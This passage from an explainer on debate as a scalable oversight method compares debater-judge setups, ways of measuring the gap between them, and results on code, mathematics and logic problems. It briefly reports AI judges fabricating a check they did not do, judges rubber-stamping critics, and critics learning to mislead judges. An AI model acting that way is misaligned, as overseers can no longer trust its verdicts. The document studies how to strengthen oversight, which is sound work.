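Fact-checks would be more reliable on a logic problem, because a program can search for a premise word for word. But they wouldn't stop a judge from trusting irrelevant premises. In the Alex problem, "every yumpus is hot" is a real premise and would pass the check, but nothing connects Alex to yumpuses. Judges can also ignore the checks. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instructions.

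Another weakness of the fictional-world experiment is that the 70B judge, with no fact-checks, was right in 98% of debates about places it knew nothing about. The results don't include a baseline for the judge without a debate, so the correct answers may have been recognisable from their wording. The dishonest debaters may also have argued badly. In a sample exchange, one accepted its opponent's main facts, about iron production and lost tolls, and disputed only their importance.

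### Giving only the debaters a solver

A tool gives the debaters an advantage without hiding any of the problem from the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) treat tool use as a separate kind of asymmetry, alongside hidden information and stronger models. They gave some debaters a calculator for school mathematics problems, while the judge, GPT-4o mini, had none. Debate rewarded defending the right answer more than consultancy did. But the main results don't isolate the calculator's effect, because they compare protocols and the debaters were also different models from the judge.

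Tools can give a much larger advantage on difficult logic problems. *HyperLogic* tested seven models on its Hard dataset with a *sandbox*, a separate computing environment in which a model can write code and use solvers. Each attempt could take up to three hours. In another condition, the models also had a library of functions for translating problems into a form solvers can use.

| Model | Accuracy with sandbox | Gain over direct answering in points | Accuracy with sandbox and library |
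|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.7% | 40.1 | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.3% | 37.3 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.3% | 26.6 | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 39.3% | 27.3 | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.0% | 16.7 | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.0% | 21.0 | 33.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20.7% | 17.7 | 31.3% |

An experimenter could therefore use Claude Opus 5 in every role, give only the debaters a sandbox, and get a gap of about 40 points. The figure is approximate because the score without tools excludes problems that the model's service blocked.

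However, the debaters would still fail on 44% of the problems, and an honest debater without a solution has little to show the judge. The experimenter could lower the failure rate by leaving out some kinds of problem, such as those that require finding a minimal set of rules that explains a contradiction. Accuracy with the sandbox was only 15.3% on these.

This kind of test could show whether a judge can use a result that it couldn't have computed. Suppose the question is how many work schedules satisfy a set of rules, and one debater claims 12 while the other claims 13. The debater who claims 13 has to list 13 different schedules. If one is invalid, the opponent can name the rule it breaks, and the judge can check that rule without a solver. If all 13 are valid, the judge can reject the lower number.

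The judge has a harder task when a debater can offer only a program's output, such as a report that no schedule exists. The experimenter could verify that the output is real, much as Khan and colleagues verified quotations, but this would prove only that the program ran. A dishonest debater could mistranslate a rule and present the verified output as proof, and the honest debater would have to point out the changed rule.

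Success in such a test would be weak evidence that a judge can supervise a better reasoner, because the debaters and the judge would reason equally well. In the sandbox, six of the seven models mostly wrote ordinary Python programs, which commonly tried possible arrangements and kept those that satisfied the rules, so the debaters' advantage would come largely from searching faster. If the judge had the same sandbox, most of the gap would disappear, and a developer would have little reason to withhold a tool that takes little compute. The test is more realistic when the computation takes a long time, since a judge with thousands of debates to assess couldn't spend three hours on each.

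Carro and colleagues prefer to create the gap by choosing debaters that outperform the judges on general leaderboards. They argue that this captures a broader advantage, including persuasion, than access to information or tools does. But the experimenter can't tell which ability made the difference. With a sandbox, the experimenter can change one thing at a time and compare the same judge alone, after a debate, and with access to the sandbox. Like letting the judge read the hidden story, the last condition shows how much of the debaters' advantage the debate passed on to the judge.

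## How can an experimenter tell whether a gap is usable?

A gap between debater and judge is usable if the judge can learn something from the debaters. One check is whether the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones more accurately than the judge can alone. In the most detailed study so far, this predicted the results on programming problems better than comparing how many problems each model solved, which predicted them poorly. That evidence comes from only a few pairs of models, so an experimenter should still test each new pair directly.

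### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in solve rates. If the debater solves a fraction D of the problems alone and the judge solves a fraction J, then:

solve-rate gap = D − J

A debater that solves 90% of the problems and a judge that solves 65% have a gap of 25 points. Both models only have to answer the problems, so the experimenter can measure the gap at every level of difficulty before running any debates. However, this measure compares how well the models find answers, while a judge has to assess answers that another model has found.

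Another measure is the share of the gap that debate closes. If the judge's accuracy after debate is A, then:

share closed = (A − J) / (D − J)

If debate raises the judge from 65% to 80%, it closes 15 of the 25 points, or 60%. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a paper on training strong models with weaker models' answers, calls a similar ratio "performance gap recovered". Kenton and colleagues used the same idea in their 2026 training experiments, where training with debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy they reached with a judge's verdicts alone and the best with the true answers.

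The share of the gap closed is a poor guide when the gap is small. If the judge scores 96% and the debater 98%, a one-point gain closes half the gap, but on 200 problems it amounts to two answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* found that differences in the share between weak models weren't informative, and reported plain accuracy instead. An experimenter also can't use the share to choose problems in advance, because measuring it requires running the debates.

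The critic's advantage compares the models at the judge's own task. The experimenter shows both of them the same proposed solutions and asks which are right:

critic's advantage = critic's macro-F1 − macro-F1 of the judge without the critic

Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). Suppose a proposer writes 60 right solutions and 40 wrong ones:

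| | Judge alone | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 16 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| F1 for right solutions | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The judge approved 54 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, and rejected 6 right ones, so its F1 for right solutions is 108/138, or 0.78. The critic's 18-point advantage comes entirely from catching wrong solutions. A judge that approved everything would be right 60% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because it would never reject a wrong solution.

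### A curve with two flat parts

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a general picture of how skill at a task depends on general ability. They rate skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't do the task at all and its skill stays flat at E₁. Skill then rises steadily until general ability reaches g₂, and stays flat at E₂ from there. On the rising part:

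skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁), where α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁)

Suppose skill rises from 900 to 1,300 as general ability goes from 1,150 to 1,350, so the slope α is 2. Models with general ratings of 1,200 and 1,300 then differ by 200 points in skill, while models rated 1,400 and 1,500 both have the maximum skill of 1,300.

Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must leave a total between 17 and 20. They asked models to write programs that play the game, and used Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbots' replies, to measure each model's general ability. The results roughly followed the curve and flattened once models found the winning strategy. Frontier models have reached a similar point on simple PrOntoQA problems.

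On the curve for solving problems, the judge should be on the rising part and the debater near the top of that part or just past it. The benchmark is saturated if both are on the upper flat part, and if both are on the lower flat part, the debaters can't teach the judge anything.

Following an argument is a different skill from solving a problem and has its own curve, and the judge has to be past the lower threshold on the curve for following arguments. Longer proofs move the solving curve to the right, so a model needs more general ability to reach the same solving skill. They should leave the other curve roughly where it was, as long as each step stays simple. Nested uses of "all" and "some" probably move both curves.

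The same paper tested debate with 13 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o. The debaters defended opposite answers for three rounds, and the judge then chose between them. On PrOntoQA and two other datasets, judges with higher general ratings did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the results changed little with the strength of either the judge or the debaters.

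Flat results for the debaters make sense if a stronger model improves both sides of the debate equally. They also mean that using stronger debaters to widen the gap wouldn't make the verdicts more accurate. But each dataset contributed only 20 questions, and the ratings compare judges with each other, not with how accurate each judge is without a debate. A judge that rated higher on PrOntoQA may have solved more of the problems itself.

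Engels and colleagues also estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the judge's. A judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimate allows for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. It is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. It gives experimenters a reason to be wary of very wide gaps, but they could not use it as a limit when choosing a debater and judge.

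### Five pairs of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues give the best evidence on which gaps are usable. In their proposer-critic debates, the critic first agrees or disagrees with the proposer's solution. Both then write two rounds of speeches, simultaneously in each round, before the judge gives a verdict. In open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. In two shorter formats without speeches, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's opening argument.

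The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The gain in the table is debate's macro-F1 minus consultancy's, in points, with a 95% interval. The critic's advantage is calculated here from the study's counts of right and wrong verdicts, so it may differ slightly from the researchers' figures.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solve rates | Solve-rate gap | Critic's advantage | Gain from debate |
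|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | 19 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | −6 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | 1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | 18 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | 12 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

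On the programming tasks, the solve-rate gap did not predict how much debate would help. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost identical gaps, but debate gave the first a 14-point gain and the second no significant gain. The smaller Qwen pair had the widest gap of the three and showed no gain. Debate could still have helped these last two pairs slightly, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains of more than about 3 to 5 points.

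Debate helped the pairs in which the critic was better than its judge at recognising wrong programs, and didn't help the others. The gpt-oss critic had no such advantage, although it was better than its judge at writing correct programs. Elasky and colleagues also considered whether each debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them. All of them were, including those in the two pairs where debate made no difference, so this couldn't explain the results either.

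Debate helped mainly by leading judges to reject more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, it cut the share of verdicts that approved a wrong solution by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, while the share that rejected a right one changed by less than 3 points. Asking a second consultant for its own solution and defence did not adequately replace a critic. It made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

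### Does the judge check what the critic says?

A critic's advantage helps only if the judge can use it. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The table covers only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
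| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reran the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case neither debater had tested. It found that the total would be 5 and rejected the program.

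The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, rejected a correct objection. The critic had pointed out that a program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The judge wrote out a table that looked like a check of the program, but it made up the claim that the program treated 0 as a special case. It approved the program with 99% confidence.

The effect of checking by itself is hard to estimate. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic had little or no advantage and the judge also checked less, so the study has no example of a good critic paired with a judge that didn't check. The researchers also hadn't yet compared Claude's labels with a person's, but small labelling errors wouldn't explain the drop from 82% to 31%.

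In a later post, Elasky and colleagues are less confident that the successful judges were checking for themselves. For Qwen3.5-35B on code, recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic's view, despite instructions to check for itself. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where judges would do worse anyway.

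In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. That is fine when the critic is honest, but a judge is needed because the critic might not be. An experimenter should therefore include some debates in which the critic is deliberately wrong and measure how often the judge rejects its verdict.

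### A better judge, a simpler prompt and no rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair on the same debates, using different judges and prompts. The original judge prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to trace the program independently. A simpler prompt left out these and similar instructions.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
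|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The scores with debate barely changed. The gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic. About half of the original 14 points had come from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing solutions. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered the scores instead, partly because the judge produced more unreadable verdicts. No single prompt is fair to every judge, so an experimenter should try several and use the one that works best without a critic as the baseline.

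The prompt results also show a weakness in using the critic's advantage as a measure. A bad prompt lowers the score the judge gets without a critic, which makes both the critic's advantage and the gain from debate look bigger. The two will therefore tend to rise together even if the critic's arguments are no more useful than before.

In the successful pairs, rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' scores, and verdicts with and without them agreed 94% to 99% of the time. If an experimenter only wants one verdict per solution, a single critique works about as well and takes less compute. But the study used prompted models and did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

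### The mathematics results

The original paper left out mathematics because the final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted a crucial step without proving it, and the answer was still correct. The updated post nevertheless added three sets of competition mathematics, pooled in this table of macro-F1 scores.

| Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone |
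|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, which brings the total to five of eight combinations of task and models. The gpt-oss pair succeeded here after failing on code, so whether a gap is usable depends on the task as well as the models.

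The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with debate, so debate only avoided the harm done by listening to a consultant. The smaller Qwen judge did 5 points worse with debate than with the solution alone. The larger pair's gain falls from 15.5 points to about 5 if the solution alone is the baseline. Any test of debate should include that baseline, since nobody has to use a consultant.

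### Objections and replies

Five pairs are very few for testing a predictor. A measure unrelated to the results would still have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. The researchers also considered other explanations that didn't fit, which makes a lucky match more likely. They call their condition a hypothesis that fits their experiments, not an established law. The wide solve-rate gaps on ARC-AGI-2 also make it hard to separate the critic's advantage from a general difference in ability.

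A commenter on the post objected that every pair came from one model family. Elasky and colleagues thought this was more likely to produce shared blind spots than easier communication, and said they would test mixed families. Until someone does, an experimenter shouldn't assume a critic's advantage over one judge will carry over to a judge from another family.

Another commenter, Julian, argued that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, and macro-F1 penalises a judge that gives one verdict much more often than the other. By his figures, a judge guessing at random would score 0.5 if it approved half the solutions and 0.18 if it approved 90% of them. The second figure should be about 0.40 if there are equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, since the judge would score about 0.64 on right ones and 0.17 on wrong ones. His concern is still valid,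 because two judges that were both guessing could differ by 10 points.

The researchers' reply shows that the judge's approval rate explains little of their result. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, while the measured gain was 14 points. The researchers also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions approved plus the share of wrong ones rejected, minus 1. A judge who guesses scores 0. Debate scored significantly higher on this measure in all five successful cases.

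The choice of measure affects how large the benefit looks. Measured by accuracy, debate's gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.6 points on code and 2.5 on mathematics. An experimenter should report accuracy and the two kinds of error alongside macro-F1.

Julian's more serious objection was that this isn't really debate, because a critic that can agree with the proposer isn't an opponent. He compared the setup to a grader with some extra scaffolding. In the adversarial version that Arnesen and colleagues used to train debaters, one side wins only if the other loses. Elasky and colleagues accept that their game isn't adversarial. They chose it so they could compare it fairly with open consultancy, where nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong, and they plan to train models on both the adversarial and non-adversarial versions.

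His objection limits what the critic's advantage can predict. Kenton and colleagues had their critic attack every solution, right or wrong. Such a critic gives the same verdict every time, so its macro-F1 doesn't measure how much it knows. It may also learn to mislead the judge, as it did in preliminary runs without a limit on its visible output, where accuracy collapsed. For adversarial debates, the experimenter has to measure separately how often the judge accepts valid objections and how often it accepts false ones.

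### Calibrating a generated logic task

A generator makes it much easier to find a usable gap, because the experimenter can keep producing new problems at any difficulty. The steps below are suggestions based on these results.

1. **Measure both models at each difficulty.** Give the debater and the judge the same new problems at several proof depths, using the best prompt for each model. Count unreadable and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.
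2. **Choose a band.** Look for depths where the judge does better than guessing but well below the debater. For proposer-critic debate, the proposer must also make enough mistakes for the critic to catch.
3. **Verify the labels.** Solve the problems with a second, independently written program, and have people compare a sample of the English text with the underlying logic. Decide whether a right answer with an invalid proof counts as right.
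4. **Test the critic's advantage.** Show the judge a set of solutions alone, have the critic assess the same ones, and compare their macro-F1. Then give the judge valid and invalid objections to single steps, to see whether it can tell them apart.
5. **Repeat for every new model.** A change of judge, prompt or reasoning limit can close the gap. Record exact versions too, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

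Label errors need particular care because a debate can make them worse. Elasky and colleagues found possible faults in 57% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark they had used earlier. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and last day, but the test expected one date fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions and failed the test. In an adversarial debate, a critic could win by correctly predicting that the test would fail a good program. Pilot debates are a good way to find such faults, since a well-argued case against a label is a reason to check it.

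The next table gives invented figures for 400 problems at each depth. Each problem's answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", so guessing scores about 33%.

| Proof depth | Debater solves | Judge solves | Solve-rate gap | Wrong solutions | Judge's macro-F1 alone | Critic's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 6 | 4 | too few errors | too few errors |
| 15 | 95% | 78% | 17 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
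| 30 | 86% | 58% | 28 | 56 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 62% | 37% | 25 | 152 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Depth 30 is a better choice than depth 60, although the two look about equally good by solve rates. At depth 30, the critic is 16 points better than the judge at recognising right solutions, and the judge still has some ability to solve problems alone. At depth 60, the critic is only 5 points better, and the judge working alone is close to guessing.

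The 56 wrong solutions at depth 30 are still too few for a precise result. If the judge approves half of them, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 13 points. Generating 1,000 new problems would give about 140 wrong solutions and narrow the interval to about plus or minus 8 points. If the judge scores 0.66 alone on the new problems and 0.78 after debate, and the critic scores 0.82, then debate has closed 12 of the 16 points, or 75% of the critic's advantage.

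If a newer judge scores 0.79 alone at the same depth, the critic's advantage falls to 3 points. The experimenter should then test depths between 30 and 60, but should not choose a depth only because the new judge solves 58% of the problems there, because the critic may also be less accurate at that depth.

### How choosing problems can bias the result

Instead of choosing a depth, an experimenter could try to create headroom by keeping only the problems that the judge got wrong, but this can make debate appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems whenever it tries. It will fail about 300 on the first attempt, then solve about 210 of those on a second attempt without any help. An experimenter who compared the first attempt with the verdicts after a debate could credit the debate with all 210.

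Keeping only the problems that the judge gets wrong also raises the share of bad labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 true-or-false problems have the wrong label, and the judge's real accuracy is 90%. The judge will get about 98 of the correctly labelled problems wrong. It will also answer about 18 of the mislabelled problems correctly, and those answers will be scored as wrong. Bad labels make up 2% of the original problems but about 16% of the 116 that the experimenter keeps.

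Keeping only problems where the debater matched the label removes most of these errors but introduces another bias. The debater then has the right answer to every problem in the test, which an overseer couldn't arrange in practice, and the test leaves out the cases where debate is most likely to fail. Dropping problems on which a model runs out of tokens can have a similar effect, because these are often the hardest. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of their questions for this and other technical reasons, but the share could be much higher with long proofs.

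The safest approach is to select problems by the generator's settings, such as proof depth and the number of irrelevant premises, and keep every valid problem those settings produce. Even then, one depth may show the widest gap in a pilot partly by chance. The experimenter should choose the depth using one set of problems, then measure the debater, the critic and the judge again on a newly generated set.
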